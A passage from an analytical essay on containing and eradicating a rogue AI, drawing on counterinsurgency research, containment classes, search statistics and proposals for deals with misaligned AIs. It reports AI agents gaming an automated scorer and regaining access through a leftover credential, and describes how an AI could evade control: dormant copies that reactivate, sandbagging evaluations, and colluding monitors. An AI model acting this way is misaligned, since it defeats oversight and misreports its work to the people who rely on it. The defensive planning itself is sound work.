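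The third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its resources. But an AI with enough freedom to win might be too independent for people to control, and a built-in off switch would give the rogue AI something to attack. Self-spreading software has also caused damage its makers did not intend, as when the Morris worm crippled thousands of computers in 1988. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built one.

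### Matching containment to the threat

Most responses would be much smaller than these. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes three classes of containment, in which responders accept more damage as the threat grows. Against an AI that actively resists, he would have officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed it was safe to lift. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt share trading during a crash.

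| Class | Against an AI that resists | For an accident | Feasibility and likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches, human approval for risky steps | The owner can act alone; harm mostly limited to one site |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Needs legal powers and help from other countries; could cause severe shortages within days |
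| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Shutdowns across many countries at once | Needs the highest political approval; could endanger billions of people |

OpenAI's response to the July attack would be in Class 0, since the company could carry it out on its own systems. Class 1 would be far more disruptive. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but an adversary might keep a network offline for weeks. Class 1 could also fail completely if an AI was running on household devices that the authorities could not reach.

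The classes are an untested way of thinking about the problem. They don't cover how to detect or confirm a threat, and Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries are grey. His paper puts counter-AI in Class 0 in one place and Class 1 in another. He also reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so the two works are not fully independent.

Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a higher class once the damage from the incident exceeds the damage the measures would cause. Taken literally, this would make responders wait too long, because past damage is a reason to act only if it helps predict what comes next. Even a damaging shutdown may be justified if an AI has done little harm but doubles every few days, whereas it may not be if the AI did great harm but has since stopped.

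### Whether a shutdown would cost defenders their informants

The wartime findings apply to these measures only by inference, and some of the harm that shelling does to a government's cause has no equivalent here. A villager whose brother dies in the shelling may join the rebels. Disconnecting a server or closing an innocent AI agent's account creates no such motive for revenge, and the agent's developer decides what it does next. So far, the argument against broad force is weaker for AI than for people.

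The other half of the argument, about information, applies better to a rogue AI. Cloud companies, banks and ordinary users would see much of what a hidden AI did, and a shutdown could deprive defenders of their help in three ways.

A broad shutdown could prevent people from reporting tips, since they couldn't send them over a network that the government has switched off. Cloud companies would also stop producing records of what the AI was doing. A quiet search would preserve both sources of information.

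A broad shutdown could also discourage companies from reporting. Suppose a cloud company reports a rogue AI, and a regulator responds by closing the entire region where the company found it. The company's honest customers lose their service, and its competitors learn not to report similar discoveries. Like Kalyvas's villager, who gains nothing by staying out of a war if the shells fall anyway, a company has no reason to check its customers and report suspicious ones if the authorities will shut it down along with everyone else. Regulators could avoid this by letting a company that reports promptly and isolates the affected machines keep the rest of its business open.

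Finally, people might blame the defender, because most would experience the outage and never see the AI. Someone who lost a week's income to a mistaken account ban might ignore the next official warning, move to a provider with looser checks, or even help an AI that offered a way around the ban. The Afghan surveys suggest that blame can depend on who people already distrust as well as on who caused the harm. Quick appeals and compensation would help if Silverman's findings about people who lost relatives in Iraq also apply to customers who lost money.

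Nobody has measured how much reporting falls after a mass account ban, and companies depend on governments in ways that villagers in a war zone may not. The law could require a cloud company to keep reporting even if its staff were angry about a ban. The formal reports might then continue, but an engineer who noticed something odd might no longer make an informal call about it.

Hazelton's argument may fit this case better than it fits some wars. A small number of companies own most of the powerful computing hardware, so an agreement with a dozen of them could bring in more information than the goodwill of millions of users. Governments could secure this cooperation through ordinary regulation and contracts, without the coercion they used in Malaya, as long as the companies expected fair treatment. But such an agreement would not cover an AI running on household devices, which only the owners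 of those devices might notice.

### When a fast shutdown beats a slow search

Suppose defenders learn of a network with ten copies. They could search quietly for 30 days and then remove every copy at once. Or they could immediately shut down the part of a cloud where nine of the copies run, and then search for the tenth, which would keep multiplying during the search. The table compares the results in copy-days (one copy running for one day). The numbers are illustrative and assume that a search removes nothing until it ends.

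| What defenders do | No growth | Doubling every ten days | Doubling every five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 30 days | 300 | 1,010 | 4,540 |
| Shut down at once, then search for 30 days | 30 | 100 | 450 |
| Shut down at once, then search for 60 days | 60 | 910 | 29,500 |

If each copy of the AI did $1,000 of damage per day, a shutdown followed by a 30-day search would save about $270,000 against a network that was not growing. It would save about $910,000 if the network doubled every ten days and $4.1 million if it doubled every five. The shutdown would be worthwhile if its total cost, including the cost to bystanders, were less than the amount saved.

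The last row shows what could happen if the shutdown drove away the people whose reports guided the search, so that finding the remaining copies took twice as long. At the ten-day rate, almost all of the benefit disappears. At the five-day rate, the defenders end up with more than six times as many copy-days as if they had never shut anything down. Fast growth is usually the best reason to hurry, but it also means that each extra day of searching adds more copy-days. It favours a shutdown only if the shutdown catches nearly everything or does not slow the search.

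Location matters for the same reason. If the shutdown reached only one copy in ten, it would save about $100,000 at the ten-day rate instead of $910,000. An early shutdown is more likely to reach every copy, because they have had less time to spread.

Defenders also have to allow for false alarms. If only one alarm in ten were real, the average saving at the ten-day rate would fall from $910,000 to $91,000, and only an outage that cost less than that would be worthwhile. That could justify disconnecting a test cluster for an afternoon, but not a city's hospitals. Quickly reversible measures also suit the first hours of a crisis, when defenders may not know who is responsible. Smith and colleagues found that the question of who was responsible was central to the players' response in RAND's exercise.

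OpenAI had a good opportunity for a quick shutdown on 27 June, but its staff let the test run behind the message board continue. The activity was still within the company's own systems, and stopping the run would have meant losing some test results. It might not have prevented the July attack, since the agents easily replaced a board they had lost, but the precaution would have done little harm. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, it moved too fast for a slow search.

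### What defenders can prepare

Preparation can make a shutdown both faster and more selective. A company that has divided its systems into small sections can disconnect one of them, instead of having to choose between disconnecting everything and doing nothing. An engineer with standing permission to stop a suspicious job can do so without waiting for an executive's approval. Rules that protect the engineer after an honest false alarm would also help, because few people will use an off switch if doing so could get them fired.

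Larger measures need agreements between companies and governments. Vermeer chose options that the United States could carry out alone because there would be no time to organise joint action during a crisis. If countries had already agreed who would call whom and which systems each would isolate, they could coordinate many local actions and avoid most of the harm of a global shutdown. Advance notice would also make countries less likely to mistake each other's emergency measures for attacks.

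Gruetzemacher emphasises preparing society to withstand a shutdown, through food reserves, spare medical supplies and backup power. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could live through it. He also argues that a credible threat to shut down infrastructure could deter an AI from attempting a takeover. That is speculative, since it assumes an AI would weigh such threats much as a government would. The supplies would be useful in an ordinary disaster even if he is wrong.

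Plans should also protect the flow of reports. Cloud companies and emergency services would need a way to communicate outside the suspect network. Hospitals and payment systems would need exemptions that an AI could not easily exploit. Defenders should copy records before they wipe or replace anything, so that they do not lose evidence as OpenAI did with the first message board.

Turning systems back on requires as much planning as turning them off. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a restricted "safe mode" while responders check them. If they restored everything at once, any dormant copy of the AI would regain the machines and connections it had before.

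## Judging whether the threat is gone

A halt in attacks, the most obvious evidence that it is safe to end a shutdown, can be misleading. In a war, rebels may stop attacking because they have lost, because they are waiting for the soldiers to leave, or because they control an area so firmly that they no longer need force there. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, which analysed American wartime records, found that communist insurgents killed selectively mainly where they had most but not all of the control. A village they held completely could therefore have as few attacks as one they had abandoned.

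A hidden AI could be quiet for similar reasons, though this is inference. Defenders may have removed every copy, or some copies may be dormant. An agent that an institution already trusts to manage its accounts may also not need to break into anything.

### Body counts and village ratings in Vietnam

From 1966, the United States tried to kill communist fighters in Vietnam faster than the other side could replace them. It therefore measured progress mainly by counting enemy dead, according to *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the American military assesses its campaigns. Commanders wanted the count to rise, so units inflated it, and some included dead civilians.

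Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that headquarters' totals of enemy dead were probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20%. Artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the deaths, and the military estimated those more cautiously. The count did more damage in the field, where officers were judged by the numbers they reported. An officer usually held a field command for six or twelve months, which was long enough to raise a body count but too short to build support for the government in a village. In one operation, the 9th Division, under a general who was later promoted, reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies.

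Even a perfect body count would not have shown who was winning. The communists could limit their losses by refusing to fight, and they were willing to lose far more people than the Americans expected. According to a HistoryNet review of Gregory Daddis's book on the subject, the Americans therefore could not tell whether a quiet enemy was too weak to fight or was waiting for a better moment.

The military also combined its monthly ratings of 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets into a single national figure for senior officials. Mushen and Schroden think this discarded the local details that mattered most. Ben Connable of RAND later studied campaign assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarises his study. He blamed an overreliance on aggregated numbers and found that in Vietnam, supplying the data "became a military objective unto itself".

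### District control in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, the American-led NATO mission rated whether the government or the Taliban controlled each district. Its commander, General John Nicholson, aimed to bring 80% of the population under government control and expected this to take about two years, according to War on the Rocks. The last reported figure was about 63%, according to Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent*. VOA's *US Stops Collecting Data Showing Afghan Government Losing Ground* (2019) reports that the government's share of districts fell to a record low of 56% and then below 54%.

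As the figures got worse, the mission changed how it presented them. In July 2018 it relabelled "insurgent controlled" districts as areas of "high insurgent activity", although it still described other districts as under government control, as Long War Journal (2019) pointed out. It stopped the assessments after October 2018. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019), from the American watchdog for reconstruction spending, quotes the mission's explanation that they were "of limited decision-making value".

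The military reasonably complained that the ratings were partly subjective. Long War Journal accepted this but kept making its own map. It is harder to justify dropping an imperfect measure just as it shows failure, without publishing a better one. Taliban attacks rose by 19% in the three months to January 2019, and the Taliban took Kabul less than three years after the last assessment.

Counts of closed accounts and cleaned machines would be poor evidence that a rogue AI is gone, because they rise with effort, as body counts did, and with every false alarm. The people fighting it would still be tempted to use them, and a developer that wants to reopen its service or an agency that wants to announce success would have a reason to prefer them. An outside body that collects and publishes its own figures, as Long War Journal did in Afghanistan, would make it harder to hide bad news by dropping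 a measure. SIGAR could only republish the mission's ratings, so it lost them when the mission stopped producing them.

### How long insurgencies last and how often they return

Connable and Libicki (2010), in *How Insurgencies End*, classified 89 insurgencies. Governments had won 28 and insurgents 26, while 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were still going on. The median length was ten years. Wars that turned clearly against the insurgents around the tenth year typically ended in about the sixteenth. When governments won, violence usually faded slowly, so a war could effectively be over for several years before either side knew.

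A decline can also reverse. Peru's Shining Path re-emerged after its apparent defeat. In Northern Ireland, a splinter group, the Real IRA, kept fighting after the 1998 peace agreement. Analysts can misjudge a quiet enemy. The study's own analysts, who collected their data in 2006, rated the Taliban as only marginally competent. Connable and Libicki concede that this rating may already have been wrong, because the Taliban were preparing a surge.

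They suggest tracking the number and quality of reports from the public as well as attacks, because people usually report more to a government that is making them safer, so a change in reporting can show a change in momentum. But they doubt the value of counting calls to tip lines, since insurgents can make false ones. They also distinguish fighters who change sides from those who go home, because some who go home may return after the harvest. By the same reasoning, a machine on which an AI has stopped running is weaker evidence of success than one that defenders have examined and rebuilt.

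Estimates of how often civil wars resume range from about a fifth to more than half, largely because researchers count different things over different periods. Walter's *Conflict Relapse and the Sustainability of Post-Conflict Peace* (2012) gives a rate of 57% for 1945 to 2009. The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* says a third of conflicts within states resume within five years of a peace accord. GSDRC's *What's in a figure?* examines a list of 49 countries that had civil wars. A second war began within five years in 13 of them, or about 26%, and later in another 12. Anyone who stopped watching after five years of peace would have missed almost half of these second wars.

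It also matters whether the same enemy comes back. *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?* (Jarland, Nygård and colleagues, 2020) found that about half of all episodes of conflict had recurred, but only about 35% of the pairs of opponents had fought each other again. The lower figure is more relevant to whether a particular AI is gone. The higher one matters too, because a different AI could use the same security flaw if nobody has fixed it. Neither is an estimate of how often rogue AI would return, since there are no cases from which to calculate a rate.

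### Why software comes back

Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. On 27 January 2021, police from eight countries announced that they had taken over its servers. They used the servers to send the infected computers an update that removed Emotet on 25 April, and by most measures the network was then gone.

On 14 November, the German security company G DATA noticed that computers already controlled by TrickBot, a separate criminal network, were downloading a new version of Emotet. The police had seized Emotet's servers and cleaned the infected machines, but some people with the code were still free, and TrickBot gave them new computers to install it on. Emotet had been absent for more than nine months, so a six-month watch would have ended before it returned.

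An AI might be able to return without human operators. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from acting freely, from eradication, which he calls "threat neutralization." An AI may survive containment in a dormant or confined state. He argues that if officials then restore the networks and computing power it used, they bring back nearly the same danger. He imagines an AI that leaves copies of itself stored on ordinary devices, with a simple program that monitors the news and restarts it when the emergency measures are ending.

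The danger might not return at full strength, because defenders would have learned how the AI worked, repaired some flaws and cancelled its credentials, and a single surviving copy would need time to multiply. But the AI might also have learned from its first failure. Gruetzemacher argues that the only sure remedy is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the affected networks and computers would be almost as reliable, but he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had been enormous.

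AI researchers and current or former officials were among the players in a Washington role-playing exercise based on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. When an AI openly went rogue, the players had it unplugged around the world. According to one player, it took them a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

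This shows what a group of informed people found plausible under rules that assumed an extremely capable AI. In a smaller example from July, OpenAI found a model version still running six days after it reported shutting down every such job. The company was searching its own machines, with its own records, for a model that had no known plan to hide.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Two searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed, if neither influences the other. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one sweep finds 60 copies of an AI, a second finds 50, and 30 copies appear in both. The second sweep found 30 of the first sweep's 60, or half. If it also found half of all the copies, its 50 must be half of the total, which gives

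60 × 50 / 30 = 100 copies.

Together, the sweeps found 80 different copies (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain unseen. Defenders should leave the copies in place until both sweeps are finished, or at least record where they were, because the second sweep cannot find a copy the first has removed.

Now suppose another 50 copies run on household devices that neither sweep can inspect. The sweeps still find 60 and 50 copies, with 30 in both, so the estimate is still 100 and nothing in the results shows that it is wrong. The true total is 150, and 70 copies are unseen instead of 20.

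The estimate also fails if some copies are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 200 copies, half of them careless and half careful, and each sweep has a 55% chance of finding a careless copy and a 5% chance of finding a careful one. Each sweep would find about 60 copies, and about 30 would turn up in both. The estimate would be about 120, which is 80 too low. Nearly all the copies found twice would be careless ones, and they make the searches look more thorough than they are.

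The method therefore fails when the AI hides well. If both sweeps found the same 30 copies and no others, the formula would give an estimate of zero remaining copies. That could mean that both searches were excellent or that both covered the same places. The estimate could also be too high. If copies that narrowly escaped the first sweep became harder for it to find but easier for the second, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would rise. For a hidden AI, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

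Researchers have used a more elaborate version of this method to count the dead in wars. In 2003, Peru's truth commission compared several lists of victims and estimated that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared in the conflict with the Shining Path, although the lists contained fewer than 25,000 names. In 2019, the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data with different assumptions about the people missing from every list and estimated about 48,000. Both estimates are far above the number of known victims, but they differ widely because they depend on those assumptions.

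### When to end emergency measures

No search can prove that nothing is left, so defenders need to decide in advance what evidence would be good enough. The first requirement should be **independent searches**. Suppose defenders think there is a 50% chance that one copy survives, and a search that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing. The chance that a copy survives falls to about 9%. If a second search of the same quality also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%, but only if the second search could find what the first would miss. If both would miss the same things, the chance stays at about 9%. To make the searches more independent, one team might search cloud companies' records while another follows payments, with neither seeing the other's results.

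A separate team could test the assumption that a search works 90% of the time by hiding harmless programs that behave like the AI and counting how many the searchers find. If they find all 40 of 40, the search could still be missing up to about 7% of such programs, with 95% confidence. Managers could also reward searchers for the share they find, which is a better measure than the number of accounts closed. However, the test shows only how well the search finds programs hidden in ways the planting team thought of, and searchers who are tested too often may learn to recognise the planted programs.

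Defenders should also **account for weights and credentials**. If they cannot trace a copy of the weights to a known source, another copy may be missing from their list. They should cancel every credential the AI could have reached, including those it never appeared to use, because a leftover key can restore its access, as one did for OpenAI's agents in July. They can also have the system raise an alarm whenever someone tries a cancelled credential. Accounting for weights works much less well when anyone can download the model, and defenders would then have to concentrate on the AI's credentials, money and stored notes.

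Even good results on these tests would leave some risk, but keeping the restrictions also has costs. If the AI's return would cause $100 million of damage, a second search that lowers the chance it survived from 9% to 1% is worth about $8 million. If the search requires another week of restrictions, it would be worthwhile at $1 million a day, but not at $2 million. Gruetzemacher's rule of keeping each measure until it is confirmed safe to lift is reasonable for an inexpensive measure such as extra monitoring, but it could keep a country's networks offline long after the shutdown had become more harmful than the remaining risk.

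**Staged relaxation** lets officials avoid making the whole decision at once. They could first restore services that people badly need and that give an AI little computing power, such as hospital records and payments, and leave large, anonymous purchases of computing power until last. Before each stage, they should write down what would make them reverse it, such as an attempt to use a cancelled credential, a newly discovered copy, or several victims reporting the same kind of attack. They should also name someone with the authority to order the reversal, ideally someone who has not already announced that the emergency is over.

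Each stage has to last long enough for a surviving copy to become noticeable. If one copy doubled every ten days and monitors could detect the network only once it had about 30 copies, each stage would have to last at least 50 days. But a copy waiting for the last restriction to end would stay quiet through every earlier stage, however long it lasted. The measures that are easiest to maintain, such as alarms on old credentials and occasional searches for the AI's files, should therefore continue for years after the more demanding ones have ended.

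## Where the comparison with insurgency fails

Counterinsurgency research can guide a response to a rogue AI only if the AI resembles an insurgent group in the ways that matter. The argument from analogy has six premises:

1. The AI is weaker than the governments and companies looking for it.
2. It survives only while bystanders keep quiet about it.
3. It wants things that its opponents could offer in a bargain.
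4. It fears losing what it has.
5. It adapts at about the speed of a human organisation.
6. The campaigns that researchers have studied resemble the next one.

If all six premises hold, what weakened insurgents should also weaken a rogue AI. Each premise supports different advice, so some of the advice could still be sound if one premise is false.

An experienced open-source investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that comparing rogue AI with human adversaries was "more restrictive than helpful". A newly discovered hacking group with Russian backing has a budget, legal worries and a sponsor whose policies scholars have studied for decades, all of which help analysts guess what it will do. A rogue AI would have no such background, and the investigator compared it to an alien invasion. Another interviewee, who had investigated human rights abuses, thought the comparison had some value if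 analysts stated which assumptions they were carrying over and which they were setting aside. Bollinger and colleagues add that an AI working inside a bank or a defence ministry does have a background, because investigators can find out what the institution asked it to do and what it could access.

### Silence and speed

Guerrillas depend on villagers' silence, but a rogue AI might only need people not to understand what they saw, as happened in July. An AI that rented servers would still depend on a provider that didn't look closely, and one with human helpers would depend on people who knew something. But the owner of a smart oven running a small model would have nothing to report. Against an AI on household devices, rewards and legal protection for tips would achieve little, and defenders would do better to secure the devices and search network records.

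Human insurgents need time to learn a new tactic and teach it to others, whereas the July agents replaced their lost message board in about a day. An AI that adapted this fast would soon get around any fixed rule it knew about, such as a spending threshold for identity checks. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that developers train models on the practices defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and compares this to giving an adversary one's war plans.

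Defenders could keep some checks secret and vary others at random. Los Angeles airport randomised its security patrols so that even a terrorist who studied them could not exploit a pattern, according to Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*. Defenders could also look for habits the AI learned in training. A copy can rewrite its notes in seconds, but its weights stay the same until someone trains it further, so a detector based on these habits should last longer than one based on an address or a password.

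### What amnesties and peace deals achieved

Berman and Matanock leave concessions out of their model, though they note that concessions can change the balance of power or end a war. Governments have often tried persuading individual fighters to leave or settling with the whole group.

South Vietnam's Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme, which began in 1963, offered amnesty to communist insurgents who defected. Charlie Company's *Chieu Hoi Program* reports almost 160,000 deserters but only 11,200 weapons, about one for every 14 people, and calls the results "meager". The weapons figure may understate the programme's achievements, since porters and village organisers often had no gun to hand in, and American units hired some defectors as scouts. But most defectors were probably not important. The typical one was 15 to 25 years old, had little or no schooling and had been with the Viet Cong for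 less than a year, according to Psywarrior's *Dai Doan Ket*. Carrier and Thomson (1966), in *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale*, studied defectors' motives using interviews and the records of more than a thousand of them, but such records can't show why everyone else stayed in the movement.

In Colombia, more than 30,000 members of right-wing paramilitary groups demobilised between 2003 and 2006. A 2005 law offered prison terms of five to eight years to those who confessed to serious crimes. Former mid-level commanders soon led new drug-trafficking groups. Oliver Kaplan and Enzo Nussio (2018) compared a survey of former fighters with police records and found that those who lived near criminal groups were more likely to return to crime, while those with strong family ties and more education were less likely to. The benefits also attracted impostors. In 2006, dozens of people surrendered as a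 unit of the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, and prosecutors later alleged that most of them had never been guerrillas.

Settlements with whole groups are harder to reach. Barbara Walter found in 1997 that about 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 55% of wars between states. She argued that rebels who disarm can no longer make the government keep its promises, and that talks usually failed unless an outside power guaranteed the rebels' safety. The FARC had reason to distrust the Colombian government's promises. It helped found a political party, the Patriotic Union, during peace talks in the 1980s, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights later held the Colombian state responsible for violence against more than 6,000 of the party's members and supporters. The FARC made peace in 2016 and most of its fighters have stayed disarmed,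 but its former chief negotiator announced a return to war in 2019.

### Offering deals to misaligned AI

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, to cooperate while they are still weak. It focuses on AIs that secretly work against their developer but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it soon with a stronger model that may not share its goals, so it might gain more from a deal than from sabotage. It could reveal its misalignment, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept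 the deal.

This proposal is meant for AIs that are still inside a company. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* briefly mentions the closest equivalent to Chieu Hoi, a sanctuary for escaped AIs that would rather retire on an allowance than try to take over. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that an allowance of about ten cents a day could be enough for an AI that preferred a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power.

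**Neither side has much reason to trust the other.** People control most of what an AI sees and remembers, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, and researchers regularly test models in invented situations, so an AI could mistake a genuine offer for another test. It also can't sue a developer for failing to pay, and it has no legal right to keep any money it receives. Developers often can't tell whether an AI has stopped sabotaging them or has only become better at hiding it.

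Distrust makes deals more expensive. If cooperating would cost an AI the equivalent of $1 million and it saw a one in four chance of being paid, the developer would have to offer at least $4 million. *A taxonomy of barriers* therefore favours buying things that people can check immediately, such as evidence of misalignment, and paying at once in a form that is hard to take back. The foundation would act much like Walter's outside guarantor, because the AI would not have to rely on the developer alone. But it would be a weaker guarantor than a foreign army, since a court or legislature could seize its money.

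**Offers may also reward threats.** Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the example of a developer that pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI might conclude that it should scheme, avoid getting caught and save the evidence. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, says a payment has to improve the AI's best cooperative option more than its best rogue option, and suggests paying only for cooperation that people can verify. A flat payment might also help, because an AI couldn't earn more by doing more damage first. Neither rule would stop later models from learning that misbehaviour can lead to an offer.

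A commenter on *A taxonomy of barriers* raises a different objection, that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their country or for humanity. The author agrees and would welcome governments as the human side of a deal. But involving them would take time, and there may not be much. If AI improves very fast, there could be only a short period when a deal makes sense, after a model stops being easy to control and before it becomes too powerful to accept anything its developer could credibly offer.

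There has been little testing. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks and offered it up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection directly to Fish.

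The July agents' only goal was to pass a test, which would probably have been easy to accommodate. A credible promise that an agent could report a task as impossible and still not fail might have removed much of their reason to cheat, but nobody had made one.

Deals with AI could also yield better information than Chieu Hoi did. A teenager who had spent a few months with the Viet Cong knew little about its leadership, whereas any copy of a model could help researchers study the goals and habits that all the copies share, though it might not know where the others were. If an AI has no goals that people could bargain over, the advice on searching, blocking money and removing copies still applies, but defenders would have to find every copy themselves, since none would come forward.

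### Whether threats would work

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. Generous and colleagues argue that it might not make sense against a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an adversary that notices threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour, and they doubt that such an AI would have the incentives to respond this way. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect. They mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it, but copying does pose a problem for deterrence, because the threat of deleting one copy is weak if the others will carry on towards the same goal.

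The reply is that an AI with lasting goals has something to lose, because it needs resources to pursue them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models this as a simple game. An AI that cares nothing for people needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. Stealing is its best option if nobody responds, but buying is better than stealing and being punished, so the AI will buy if it expects punishment. It will expect punishment only if punishing it would harm people less than tolerating the theft. A threat to shut down a country's networks would therefore not be credible unless the AI was doing enormous harm.

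Thompson also considers an AI too strong to punish. It might still hold back if people could move to a rival AI, or if it planned to live off what people produce for a long time. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave it, and it cares only about the short term. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives less reason for hope. In its model, an AI gives a group of people the value of their cooperation only if it can't get the same cooperation elsewhere. An AI that could replace human workers with machines would have little reason to keep trading with people.

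In Thompson's basic game, people always know about the theft. A hidden AI might expect to get away with it. Let *S* be what it gains from an undetected theft, *E* what it gains from honest trade, *P* what punishment costs it, and *p* the chance that people catch it. Honest trade is the better choice only if

p > (S − E) / (S + P).

If the AI's payoff is 10 for an undetected theft, 4 for honest trade and −8 for a theft that is caught and punished, defenders have to catch it more than a third of the time to deter theft. If honest trade is worth nothing, that threshold rises to about 56%. The threat of punishment therefore works better when the AI also has a legitimate way to get something it wants.

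The July attack fits this fairly well. The agents expected an automated scorer, and this influenced them, but many saw no honest way to pass, so they tried to fool the scorer instead of giving up cheating. This is only one episode, and the agents were not trying to survive beyond the test, so it is weak evidence about an AI with long-term plans.

An AI inside a company has more to lose from discovery than one that has escaped. Redwood Research compares it to a disloyal employee, who loses access once caught, whereas an outside attacker can open another account and try again. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AIs more to lose by letting them hold assets through a new kind of company that courts could monitor and dissolve. An AI might behave well only until it had gathered enough resources to stop obeying the law, but the paper argues that a misaligned AI would want resources anyway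 and would otherwise get them in less visible ways.

If a rogue AI does not fear loss, defenders should judge each measure only by how much it limits what the AI can do. Closing a payment account would still leave the AI with less money, but punishing one copy would not deter the others.

### When the AI is no longer the weaker side

Insurgents rarely become much stronger in a few weeks, but Islamic State did when it took Mosul in June 2014. Iraq's army left behind about 2,300 Humvees, according to the country's prime minister. The group then held territory and fought along front lines, where tips were less useful.

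A conflict with a rogue AI stops being irregular when finding the AI is no longer enough to let defenders stop it. This could happen because the AI can move or copy itself faster than they can act, because a government refuses to cut the power, or because a hospital or an army has come to depend on the system. The same AI could be easy to remove in one country but not in another.

Adding copies would probably not be enough to change the balance, because the AI would have to take much of the hardware it needed from the companies trying to shut it down. Without that obstacle, a network that doubled every ten days would catch up with defenders who had 1,000 times its computing power in about 100 days. A jump in ability is more worrying. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects would improve drastically once it could do all AI research itself, since it could then help build its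 successor and people would oversee less of the work.

Defenders would get better AI as developers train new models, while a rogue AI's stolen weights would stay the same unless it could improve them or switch to a newer model that anyone can download. Time could therefore favour the defenders, provided they can trust the AI they use.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* shows why that condition matters. In its model, different versions of an AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned versions give some of their resources to people, while misaligned versions keep everything unless monitors catch them and take part of it. Suppose aligned versions give up 10%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and take 30% of their resources, misaligned versions as a group lose 15% on average and gradually die out.

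Now suppose the monitors are AIs from the same population, and misaligned monitors report nothing. If a third of the population is misaligned, monitors catch only a third of the offenders instead of half, and the average loss falls to 10%. Above that share, misaligned versions grow faster than aligned ones and take over the population. The numbers are illustrative and real AI systems don't reproduce this neatly, but the model gives a reason to use monitors from a different developer or ones that don't rely on AI.

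Defenders might not notice when the balance of power changes, since a capable AI can gain by seeming less capable in evaluations. After the change, deals would be harder to make, because *Dealmaking AI* lists the lack of a decisive advantage as one of the conditions deals typically require. Tips and the removal of single copies would also matter less. Berman and Matanock suggest that in a symmetric war, recruits and other resources matter more than information. For an AI, the equivalents would be chips, electricity and access to institutions, which defenders would have to secure beforehand. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing dedicated teams and placing resources in advance. They warn that defence planners are used to slow change, and that even modest modifications to nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

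### What the war studies leave out

Berman and Matanock acknowledge that a disproportionate share of the recent evidence comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where foreign armies did much of the fighting. Villagers who expect foreign soldiers to leave may discount what those soldiers offer, a problem practitioners call "renting hearts and minds". A cloud company doesn't expect its own government to leave, so it might cooperate more readily than the war evidence suggests. Recent studies also underrepresent armies that ignored rules on the treatment of civilians, though by various counts these armies account for 20 to 33% of cases.

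The records are uneven. Soldiers mostly record what happens where they are present, and two studies of aid in Afghanistan drew their samples from relatively safe areas. Officials also influenced the figures. *The War in Numbers*, a history of Vietnam War statistics, describes how General Paul Harkins, who commanded American forces there until June 1964, pressed for figures that showed progress.

Most of the studies count attacks in a village or district, which doesn't show who won. In 2006 and 2007, an alliance between American forces and Sunni tribes greatly reduced violence in Anbar. Those gains collapsed in 2014, which Berman and Matanock blame on a local ally with little motivation to control parts of its own territory. Data on attacks also leave out groups that hide without attacking. A rogue AI that spent a year quietly gathering money would resemble these groups, which researchers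 know least about.

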